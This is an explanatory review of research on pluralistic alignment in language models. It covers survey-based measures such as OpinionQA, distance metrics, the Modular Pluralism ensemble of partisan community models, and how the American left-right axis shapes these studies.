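# The United States left-right axis in research on viewpoint diversity in language models

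## What pluralism research measures and where a political scale enters

Pluralistic alignment aims to make a language model represent many human viewpoints instead of one averaged viewpoint. Researchers who pursue it need some way to sort viewpoints, and much of the best-known work sorts them as Americans do, along a left-right axis. In the United States, the left end of this axis is usually called liberal and the right end conservative, with the Democrats to the left of the middle and the Republicans to the right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of models' answers to a political quiz in 14 languages, describes existing evaluations as overwhelmingly English-centric and designed around American political culture. How much that matters depends on what a project measures, which varies widely among projects described as pluralism research.

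### How a model answers a survey question

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns these probabilities in pre-training, on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposed roadmap for the field, object that this procedure fits a model to the "average" preference and so treats disagreement among people as noise.

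Next-token probabilities make it easy to give a model an opinion poll. The researcher enters a question with lettered options and records the probability of each letter. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this with American survey questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They kept only the probabilities of the letters, excluded the "refused" option, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. For example, if a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 goes to other tokens, dividing each letter's probability by 0.60 yields 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. These figures can be compared with the percentages from a human poll. Santurkar and colleagues call the result the model's opinion distribution, but say they do not take models to have opinions of their own.

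Researchers can also get such numbers by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking it to state percentages outright. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, warn that these procedures measure different things and are not interchangeable.

### Three kinds of pluralism on one question

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation funded mainly by its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts, has for years asked Americans whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, or illegal in all. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60% of American adults wanted abortion legal in all or most cases and 38% wanted it illegal in all or most. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism that a model could show on this question.

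Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". On abortion, the model would present the case for full legality, the case for prohibition and the positions between them, without choosing one. Wu and Bodhwani propose two scores. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that people support. If people hold six distinct positions and the answer gives four, three of which are among the six, coverage is 3/6 and validity is 3/4. Validity is needed because a model could raise its coverage just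 by listing more views.

The result of the "significant swaths" test depends on which population is meant. Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe* (2024) covers 27 places and reports that 95% of Swedes, 63% of Americans and 8% of Nigerians want abortion legal in all or most cases. Opposition to legal abortion easily passes the test in the United States but might well fail it in Sweden. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a badly drawn window also produces false balance, because it gives a fringe view the same standing as a common one.

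Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer from a requested viewpoint, whether that of a group, a school of thought or a single value. If a model asked to answer as an American conservative always argued for banning abortion, it would sound right but misrepresent the group. In the same Pew report, 30% of American conservatives supported legal abortion, compared with 94% of liberals. Sorensen and colleagues worry about this kind of flattening. Wu and Bodhwani test for it by measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's recorded answers, first without the instruction to adopt the group's viewpoint and then with it. If the instruction does not shrink that gap, the model has moved away from its default without moving towards the group.

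Distributional pluralism means that the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of opinion in a given population. In an earlier Pew Research Center breakdown of views on abortion, 25% of American adults said it should be legal in all cases, 34% legal in most, 26% illegal in most and 13% illegal in all. A model that matched this population would choose "legal in all cases" about one time in four, but it would be a poor match for Sweden or Nigeria. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that someone must choose the population beforehand, and they ask, without answering, which population a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT should match. They also note the drawback that a well-matched model will often express a harmful opinion if that opinion is common.

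A model can gain one kind of pluralism while losing another. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers to each of 434 short controversial questions from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, most answers took one side, and the side varied more among the five answers. Afterwards, far more answers presented both sides, and the five answers were more alike. Fine-tuning therefore reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism. Llama 2 is now an old model and the finding may not hold for current ones, but it shows why a claim that one model is "more pluralistic" than another needs to specify the kind of pluralism.

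### Two ways to measure the distance between answers

Comparing a model's answers with a population's requires a measure of how far apart they are. Research on opinion surveys mostly uses two such measures, which can give very different results.

In a hypothetical population, everyone answers that abortion should be legal in all cases. Model A always answers "legal in most cases", and model B always answers "illegal in all cases". Most people would say that model A is closer to the population's view.

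The Wasserstein distance agrees with them. To compute it, we number the four options 1 to 4 and treat each set of answers as a pile of sand spread over those positions. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share of the sand moved times the number of steps it travels. All the sand moves one step for model A and three steps for model B, so the distances are 1 and 3.

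The Jensen-Shannon distance takes no account of order. Write P for the population's shares, Q for the model's, and M for the average of the two. Then:

JS divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

The population puts all its probability on option 1, where M has ½, so KL(P‖M) = log₂(1/½) = 1. Model A puts all its probability on option 2, where M also has ½, so KL(Q‖M) = 1. The divergence is therefore 1, and so is its square root. The calculation for model B is the same, with option 4 in place of option 2. Both models score the maximum of 1 because neither ever gives the population's answer. With natural logarithms, the distance would be about 0.83 for both. Wu and Bodhwani rightly want authors to state the base and whether they report the divergence or its square root.

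These details affect published scores. Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives model A 0.67 and model B 0. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the Jensen-Shannon distance from 1, which gives both models 0. Similarity scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

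Which measure is better depends on the answer options. The Wasserstein distance suits ordered options, but numbering them 1 to 4 makes every step equal, and the step from "legal in most cases" to "illegal in most cases" is surely larger than the step from "legal in all" to "legal in most". The Jensen-Shannon distance is safer where the options have no natural order, as when one of them is "not a moral issue". Both measures can miss errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% in favour of some option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures gets each group badly wrong but still matches the combined population exactly, at 50%.

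Neither calculation involves left or right, so researchers who want a political scale have to add one. The Wasserstein distance uses the order of the options within one question, and a researcher can average it over hundreds of questions without placing the model on a political scale.

### The four choices behind every project

Every project chooses, openly or by default, its communities, reference population, scale and raters, and the left-right axis can enter through any of these four choices.

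The communities are the groups whose viewpoints count. They may be the groups a model has to imitate on request or the groups that supply text for an ensemble. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such ensemble, in which a base model works with several community-specific models. Wu and Bodhwani observe that no later weighting can bring back a group that was never in the set. Equal weights also make influence depend on how the communities are divided, since splitting one into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

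In American projects the communities are often liberals and conservatives, or Democrats and Republicans. American liberals generally favour a larger role for government in the economy and social welfare, and more permissive positions on matters such as abortion. Conservatives generally favour lower taxes, less regulation and more traditional social norms. (In much of Europe, "liberal" often describes parties that favour free markets.) These ideological labels overlap only partly with the party labels. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that, on average in 2025, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, but only 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal. Each party had 27% of adults identifying with it, while 45% called themselves independents. Including independents who lean towards a party raised the Democratic share to 47% and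 the Republican share to 42%. Researchers who compare a model with "Democrats" should say which of these groups they mean.

Even within the United States, the labels leave out much about people's political views. *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, a Pew report (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026), sorted 10,357 American adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values, without using party. Economic conservatism unites the groups on the right, while those on the left broadly share views on the social safety net and the value of diversity. But most Americans were neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative, and about 15% of Republicans and Republican leaners were in groups left of centre.

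The reference population is the people whose recorded opinions a model's answers are compared with. These opinions often come from three sources: Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing survey panel of adults in the United States; Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which covers many countries; and the World Values Survey. An international network of social scientists, the World Values Survey Association, has run the World Values Survey in waves since 1981 with a largely uniform questionnaire. Some kinds of pluralism have rarely been tested against some kinds of population. For example, among the 29 papers that met their stricter criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found none that tested Overton pluralism against the views of a particular country or subgroup.

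The scale combines many answers into a result. That result may be an average distance, which has no political direction, or a position on one or two axes, which does. A position is easier to show in a chart, but researchers have to decide, for each question, which answer counts as left and which as right.

Finally, raters judge whether an answer is balanced, whether a view is reasonable, or whether a response sounds like the group it is meant to represent. Raters may be members of the public, experts or other models. Lake and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to classify each answer as yes, no or both. People also rate answers during training. North Americans gave most of that feedback for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied.

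### Three meanings of "US-centric"

Critics often call this research US-centric, but the term conflates three claims: that the people studied are American, that the categories are American parties and ideologies, and that the study reduces opinion to one or two dimensions, as American commentary tends to do. Any one of these can be true of a study without the others.

Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset US-centric because all the respondents live in the United States. Their 60 demographic groups cover party and ideology, but also age, religion and marital status, and their main score is an average distance that has no left-right direction. The nine groups that Kiley and colleagues use are also all American, but they are neither parties nor points on a scale.

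Researchers can reduce political views to a few dimensions without American data. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compares models with Swiss parties on Swiss questions and still interprets the results on a left-right axis. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses votes in parliaments to place models and parties on a two-dimensional map, whose axes come from a survey in which political scientists rate European parties. Researchers can also apply American categories without American respondents. They could, for example, ask models to answer Brazilian survey questions "as a liberal" and "as a conservative", in the American sense of those words.

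These problems need different remedies. Adding respondents from thirty countries would solve the first problem but would not change a chart that plots political views on two axes. Replacing Democrats and Republicans with Swiss parties would solve the second, but the study may still place those parties on the same left-right axis.

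## Community models trained on American partisan text

An ensemble of community models needs an explicit list of groups, so the choice of communities is the easiest of the four to trace. Each community model is a small language model that researchers have further trained on text from one group to represent that group's views. The best-known list, from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), has six entries: left, centre and right for news, and the same three for the discussion site Reddit. This list grew out of American research on partisanship between 2022 and 2024. The models in those experiments are several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but later projects still use the method and its code.

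### One model per party

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) wanted to give Democrats and Republicans a way to look into each other's worldviews. They started with 1,074,650 active Twitter users in the United States and a list of 930 politicians' accounts. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The thresholds differ because Democrats outnumbered Republicans on Twitter by about 2.65 to 1, and the researchers wanted a similar ratio in their sample.

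The rule labelled 182,788 users as Democrats and 72,186 as Republicans, together less than a quarter of the users. It excluded anyone who followed politicians from both parties or from neither. The two "communities" therefore consist of committed partisans rather than Democrats and Republicans in general.

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, each on about 4.76 million tweets from one side. To measure a party's attitude to Joe Biden, they gave that party's model the words "Joe Biden is the" and had it complete the sentence 1,000 times. A second program scored each completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and they used the average as their measure of the party's stance.

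They checked these stances against the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys of voters. In April 2020, one survey asked 3,080 adults to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of these 30 items, the researchers checked whether the two models matched the survey on which party's respondents gave the higher average rating. With the best wording of the prompt, the models were right 97.33% of the time, or on about 29 of the 30 items.

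This result is less impressive than it sounds. Democrats gave the higher rating on 21 of the 30 items, so always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. Searching the same tweets for each person's surname and averaging the sentiment got 28 items right, without any community model. The test also checks only which party's rating is higher, so the models would pass the item on Donald Trump even if the Republican model rated him only very slightly higher than the Democratic model did. It does not measure disagreement within a party. With the best prompt, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's were copies of tweets in the training data, so the models were largely repeating what partisans had already written.

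Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only the "classic red and blue polarization", but say that others can easily extend the method to any community. This is too optimistic in one respect, because the labelling rule needs two parties whose followers rarely overlap. In a country with eight parties and a coalition government, many committed voters will follow politicians from more than one party, and the rule would exclude them.

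In *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, EBanks and Jain (2026) call the method a scalable instrument and propose using it to map partisan worldviews across American communities. They would define groups by geography but still divide them between the two parties.

### Six corpora from a study of bias

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied whether politically slanted training text produces slanted models, and whether the slant then affects how well those models detect hate speech and misinformation. They needed collections of text, or corpora, with a known slant.

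For news, they divided an existing dataset of articles into left, centre and right according to AllSides, an American company that rates the political leaning of news outlets. For Reddit, they used another study's lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits (the site's topic forums). No such list existed for the centre, so they used subreddits that are not about politics. After removing posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, they had six corpora of roughly similar size.

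The Reddit "centre" thus consists of people talking about other subjects, not of moderates. It is a sensible comparison for an experiment on slant but an odd community, since nobody in it needs to hold centrist opinions.

Feng and colleagues further trained two older models on each corpus and gave the resulting models a political quiz. The models generally shifted toward the leaning of their training text, but most of the shifts were small. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. Combining the partisan models raised accuracy in detecting misinformation to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single partisan model.

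That is a reasonable argument for using partisan models together to check claims about American politics, which is what the misinformation test contained. It does not show that the six corpora cover the range of human opinion, and Feng and colleagues do not claim this. Their ethics statement describes the paper's framing as American and not universally applicable.

### How Modular Pluralism combines the models

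Shangbin Feng, the first author of the 2023 study, also led the work on *Modular Pluralism*, which used the six corpora for its default communities. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on each corpus. They seem to have chosen these corpora largely for convenience, since the paper describes them as existing resources that it reuses.

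A practical advantage of the system is that its base model can be a commercial one whose internals are not public, as long as it provides token probabilities. The base model uses the six community models in one of three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined.

- For Overton pluralism, all six community models write a comment on the question, and the base model summarises the comments into one answer.
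- For steerable pluralism, the base model reads the six comments, picks the one that best reflects the requested attribute, such as a party or a religion, and writes its answer from that comment.
- For distributional pluralism, the base model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer option. This produces six sets of probabilities, and the system averages them.

In all three modes, the list of communities limits which comments the base model receives. If a user requests a Hindu perspective on a question about marriage, the base model has to pick the most suitable of six comments, all from models trained on left, centre and right text from mostly American sources. The base model may know a good deal about Hinduism, but that knowledge will not come from the community models.

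In the Overton mode, the final answer often leaves out comments from the community models. The researchers measured this with an automatic test of whether one text implies another. On average, 51.2% of the comments were reflected in the final answer, and about a third of the sentences in the answers contained material that no community model had supplied. Comments from the Reddit models were reflected more often than those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%).

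The printed examples also raise a doubt about how partisan the communities are. In one, the six models comment on putting an injured animal out of its misery. All six accept that this can be right, several recommend consulting a vet, and it would be hard to guess which comments came from the left and which from the right. In another, about taking down the message board 4chan, the combined answer refers to free speech as protected by the First Amendment. The reference is natural because an American company hosts 4chan, but it also shows the system defaulting to American law when the question names no country.

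### The limit on reweighting

The distributional mode has an explicit formula:

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the set of answer probabilities that the base model gives after reading community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. As an example of suitable weights, *Modular Pluralism* gives the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States.

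These party shares had no effect on the published results. According to an appendix, the six models were weighted equally by default, at one sixth each. It is also unclear how three party shares would apply to six models, or which share the non-political subreddits would get.

Still, the formula suggests a tempting solution for other countries: keep the models and change the weights. A small invented example shows why this does not work in general. Suppose that there are three communities, and that the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 after reading their comments. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is:

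0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.50

If the population is at 0.6, shifting some weight to the first community will match it. But if 95% of the population says yes, as in Sweden on legal abortion, giving the first community all the weight yields only 0.8. A weighted average always falls between its lowest and highest inputs, so no choice of weights can reach 0.95. That would require a community at 0.95 or higher, either a new one or one of the existing three with a changed answer.

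A second problem is easier to miss because it appears only when two questions are considered together. For example, the same three communities, whose probabilities of favouring legal abortion are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, might have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of favouring tax cuts. Each community's two probabilities add up to 1, so the two weighted averages must also add up to 1, whatever the weights. No weighting can therefore reproduce a population in which 70% favour legal abortion and 70% favour tax cuts, even though 0.7 is within the range for each question separately.

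This is a problem of issue bundling, the tendency of people who hold one political position to hold certain others. If the communities bundle issues as American partisans do, every weighted average of them will bundle issues the same way. A researcher could choose new weights for each question, but those weights would no longer describe the sizes of any communities. They would be fitted to the survey result, which the researcher would need in advance.

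In practice, the limit is less strict than the example suggests. In the tests on national opinion, the prompt also told the base model which country it was from, so its probabilities could change between countries even though the six community models stayed the same. How far this compensates for the missing communities can only be judged from the results.

### The results by country

*Modular Pluralism* compares the system's answers with survey responses from many countries in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from Durmus and colleagues, using Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better). Among the seven countries the paper reports separately, the average improvement over the base model alone was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. The paper connects this difference with the American and Western content of the six corpora.

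The averages cover four model versions, which differ a great deal:

| Base model | US, alone | US, with the six | Nigeria, alone | Nigeria, with the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, unaligned | .283 | .217 | .274 | .296 |
| Llama2-13B, aligned | .294 | .228 | .324 | .311 |
| ChatGPT, unaligned | .329 | .237 | .322 | .266 |
| ChatGPT, aligned | .408 | .288 | .423 | .321 |

"Unaligned" means before fine-tuning on human preferences and "aligned" means after it. (For ChatGPT, the unaligned version is an OpenAI model that the researchers assume, without being certain, to be its predecessor.)

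In the table's first row, the unaligned Llama2-13B on its own was slightly closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. Adding the six community models moved it much closer to American opinion and further from Nigerian opinion. A plain prompt that named the country and asked for diverse perspectives reduced the distance from Nigerian opinion to .260, lower than either Nigerian figure in that row.

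For the aligned ChatGPT, however, the Nigerian distance fell by 24%. Some of this drop may have little to do with whose views the community models reflect. Aligned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, while real populations are divided, so almost anything that spreads out the probabilities will reduce the distance, and averaging six sets of them does this. On OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' set of American survey questions, the entropy (a measure of spread) of the aligned ChatGPT's answers rose from 0.40 to 0.71 with the community models. The researchers point out that the unaligned version's entropy hardly changed, so greater spread cannot explain its gains.

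On OpinionQA, the system also helped most with partisan differences, the distinction its communities were built on. When the task was to answer as a member of a given American group, aligned models with community models improved on the best alternative by 8.9% on average across all kinds of groups, and by 12.8% for political parties. For race, plain prompting of Llama2-13B did slightly better than using the community models (47.5% against 46.6%).

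### Continents as communities

The researchers saw the problem and tried another list. They took CultureBank, a collection of statements about customs around the world, divided it by continent, and trained one community model per continent. They then tested these models in place of the partisan ones, and also a mixture of both. The results for ChatGPT were:

| Test | Partisan | Continental | Mixture |
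|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant values covered (higher is better) | .290 | .258 | .378 |
| Judging a situation by a given value (higher is better) | .730 | .605 | .783 |
| OpinionQA (marked as lower is better) | .346 | .475 | .470 |
| Distance on moral dilemmas (lower is better) | .153 | .140 | .136 |
| Distance on GlobalOpinionQA (lower is better) | .316 | .322 | .300 |

*Modular Pluralism* concludes that cultural models hurt on the American survey and that a mixture works best elsewhere. The table supports this, but on GlobalOpinionQA the continental models alone did slightly worse than the American partisan models. Adding the continental models to the partisan ones brought the system closer to world opinion, but replacing the partisan models with them did not. The mixture presumably contained more models than either set alone, so some of its advantage may come from the number of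 comments rather than from who made them.

The comparison table calls for caution because it marks OpinionQA as lower-is-better without explanation, while the main results report accuracies, where higher is better. The table's figures do not match those accuracies and are not error rates either, so they are probably some kind of distance, and the paper's reading is probably right. If they were accuracies, they would show that the continental models helped.

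In the same comparison, the row for the partisan models with Llama2-13B is also identical to the row that a later table gives for the smaller Llama2-7B. If the continental and mixed rows come from the 13B model, they should be compared with the 13B score in the later table. The mixture then no longer scores better on the coverage of values (.248 against .294), though it still does on GlobalOpinionQA. The ChatGPT figures do not have this problem, so they are safer to rely on.

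In another experiment, the researchers kept the six partisan models and added a single continental one. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance to survey answers from Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding the African model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same, which suggests that the gains were not simply due to having a seventh model. This is the best evidence in the paper that adding a model for a missing community can partly make up for its absence, but the gains are small. For the unaligned Llama2-13B, a 6.7% reduction would lower the distance for Nigeria from .296 to .276, about what it was before any community models were added.

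For political questions, a party seems at least as good a community to model as a continent. A party's supporters share at least some positions, and pollsters can ask them whether a model represents their views correctly. Asia has no comparable group of supporters, and a single Asian model has to represent both Japan and India, including every party and religion in each.

The source of the text is a further problem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* from English-language comments on TikTok videos with hashtags for cultural difference and culture shock, and later added material from Reddit. Few entries concern politics, and many probably come from travellers and migrants. Typical entries say that people in Japan do not tip, or that Americans in France are shocked by their electricity bills. Shi and colleagues also filtered out toxic comments and some controversial ones, which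 may have removed much of the political disagreement.

The TikTok part of the data alone distinguishes 730 cultural groups, including Californians, Asian Americans and international students, and records for each custom what share of the comments agreed about it. *Modular Pluralism* merged all of these groups by continent.

There is still a case for modelling by continent. *Cultural Palette* (2024) describes an ensemble of five continental agents, which it combines for each country. It reports that continental data alone were enough to adapt answers to individual countries, and that the system beat five other pluralistic methods. If this holds up, researchers would not need to collect separate data for nearly two hundred countries. But the evidence comes from measures of cultural and semantic fit, and a model that captures how people in a country greet each other may not capture how they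 divide over abortion or taxes.

A weakness of both lists is that a single model represents each group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should stop treating communities as uniform bundles of preferences and model the disagreement within them.

### Plugging in other communities

*Modular Pluralism* says that any publicly available community model could be plugged in, so the six partisan models are only a default. This is true of the software, and it is an advantage over retraining a large model each time someone notices a missing group. The experiment with the African model shows that adding a model can work.

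Adding a model for a missing community is a limited solution because somebody has to build that model first. The paper concedes that collecting text from particular communities at scale might be difficult, and that people who belong to several communities pose a further problem. The American corpora were easy to assemble because AllSides had already rated the outlets and other researchers had already sorted the subreddits. A team that wanted left, centre and right models for Kenya would first have to find out whether those categories make sense there, and then sort the sources itself.

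Default communities can also carry over into other papers' experiments. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) proposes a role-driven system for medical questions and compares it with Modular Pluralism, using the official code and settings. If those settings included the default communities, Modular Pluralism was answering medical questions with help from models trained on partisan news and Reddit. Outperforming it would then be little evidence of how well Modular Pluralism could do with suitable communities.

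*Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) is inspired by Modular Pluralism but builds its agents around cultures, so that the response adapts to the user's culture. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, suggests showing the different voices separately so that users can contest each one. That would at least let users see which communities are included. A user in Lagos who gets a blended answer cannot tell that all six community models were trained on text from mostly American sources.

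The largest departure comes from the same research group's *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They asked 236 researchers around the world to contribute models they had already trained, rather than drawing up a list of communities. They received 61 models and combined up to 32 of them in various ways. On a test of whether a given value supports or opposes an action, the best combination scored 77.3%, while the two largest single models in the comparison, both from 2024, scored between 53.7% and 56.3%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 50.5%.

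The researchers also compared a pool of eight American models with pools of eight that included progressively more foreign models. The average improvement from the least to the most diverse pool was 18.8%. The scores cover general tasks such as reasoning and factual knowledge, so they do not show that the most diverse pool came closer to anyone's political opinions.

Open contribution can also exclude people. Feng and colleagues kept the 32 models with the best test scores as their default pool, which would exclude a group with a weak model. They also found that someone who submits many copies of one model can take over any system that selects a single contributor for each question. They report that taking part only meant agreeing to the use of an existing model, that all the contributors were academics, and that most of the models came from the United States. University research groups have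 replaced the left and right as the communities represented, and their models differ mainly in what they were built to study.

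## Pew's panel of Americans as the reference population

Researchers often compare language models' answers with those of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Pew recruits panelists by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, pays them to take part, and reaches households without internet access by phone or by lending them tablets. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 9,750 of the 11,184 panelists sampled for a survey in May and June 2026 responded. The response rate falls to 3% when it counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, so Pew weights the answers to correct for uneven participation.

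### How OpinionQA works

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 of the panel's polls, conducted between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 questions on subjects including guns, privacy, family life and trust in science.

OpinionQA uses Pew's polls for practical reasons. Pew's researchers choose topics of public interest and test the wording in focus groups and interviews. They often ask a question in open-ended form first, to learn which answers to offer. The multiple-choice questions are easy to put to a language model. Pew also releases individual respondents' answers with their demographic details, so anyone can work out how a particular group answered. OpinionQA uses 12 of these details to define its 60 groups.

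The score compares two sets of answers, such as a model's and a group's, on each question and averages the results:

alignment = average of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

WD is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of answer options, so N − 1 is the largest distance possible. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither good nor bad", its number is the average of the other options' numbers.

The score is more lenient than it looks. In 2026, Pew compared its panelists' answers with those of AI respondents, and Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives these percentages for how well "stands up for what he believes in" describes Donald Trump:

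| | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 38 | 27 | 14 | 21 |
| AI respondents | 39 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the second row into the first requires moving responses by an average of 0.57 steps. Dividing by N − 1 = 3 gives 0.19, so the alignment is 0.81, even though the AI respondents gave none of the negative answers that 35% of Americans chose. Gaps of a few hundredths between OpinionQA scores can therefore matter.

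### What the 2023 study found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them long since superseded. Four had only gone through pre-training, and developers had tuned the other five to follow instructions or human preferences. The table shows scores for an early OpenAI model without such tuning (davinci) and for a later one with it (text-davinci-003):

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
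|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |

The tuned model scored lower than davinci for every group in the table, including liberals, but its scores fell most for conservatives, poorer people and those with less education. People usually summarise this result by saying that human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, which is true only in relative terms.

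The general drop probably has a lot to do with how concentrated the tuned model's answers were. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, as it did for approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues then compared the model with an artificial version of each ideological group in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of the artificial liberals and moderates. If the evaluation had used only the most common answer, the model would have scored as highly representative of Democrats.

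Some of the worst-represented groups had little to do with party. All nine models poorly represented the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who attend religious services often. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier model were 65 or older. This fits the result for older people, although the researchers caution that OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

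They also told the models which group to imitate, using 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. Most models moved closer to the requested group, but by about the same amount for every group, so the poorly represented groups stayed behind the others.

### The partisan gap as a unit of measurement

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. They also calculated how closely certain pairs of groups agreed on divisive topics. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on climate change, which is the comparison given in the abstract.

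The partisan gap thus became the unit for a score that does not itself measure left or right. This is convenient for American readers, who have a good sense of how far apart the parties are on climate change, but a reader in Japan would learn much less from it. The comparison is also slightly odd because it sets an average over all topics beside one topic chosen for being divisive. The gap between agnostic and Orthodox respondents on abortion was similar in size on the same scale and was an alternative that did not involve parties.

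The dataset is much less partisan than this headline suggests. Only 34 of its questions come under the heading "two party system", compared with 155 on attitudes to gender and 113 on news and social media. The scores do give some reason to focus on politics. For text-davinci-003, the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.060 for ideology, 0.032 for education, 0.016 for income and 0.006 for age. But for davinci, the gap was wider for religion (0.040) than for ideology (0.024), so that model's results alone would give little reason to lead with politics.

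Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset US-centric and ask for equivalents elsewhere. They describe it as a probe for understanding models, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", since a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

### From probe to benchmark

Researchers have optimized for OpinionQA anyway. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) calls it a popular dataset for simulating people and for aligning models with plural preferences. *Modular Pluralism* reported its gains on OpinionQA as evidence that its ensemble works, and *SimBench* (2025) included 736 OpinionQA questions in a larger benchmark. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025) used only the poll on political views.

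Many of these papers use the name OpinionQA for a set of about 500 contentious questions. The set tends to leave out questions on which old and young Americans, or religious and secular ones, mostly agree. That makes it sensible for testing whether a model can tell American groups apart, but a poor sample of American opinion and an even poorer guide to what divides people elsewhere.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to raise the score. They fine-tuned models to predict how each of 22 American groups had answered 3,229 questions from American Trends Panel polls that OpinionQA had not used. They then tested the models on OpinionQA by average Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. Spreading the answers evenly over all the options gave a distance of 0.178, and two samples of real people differed by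 about 0.031.

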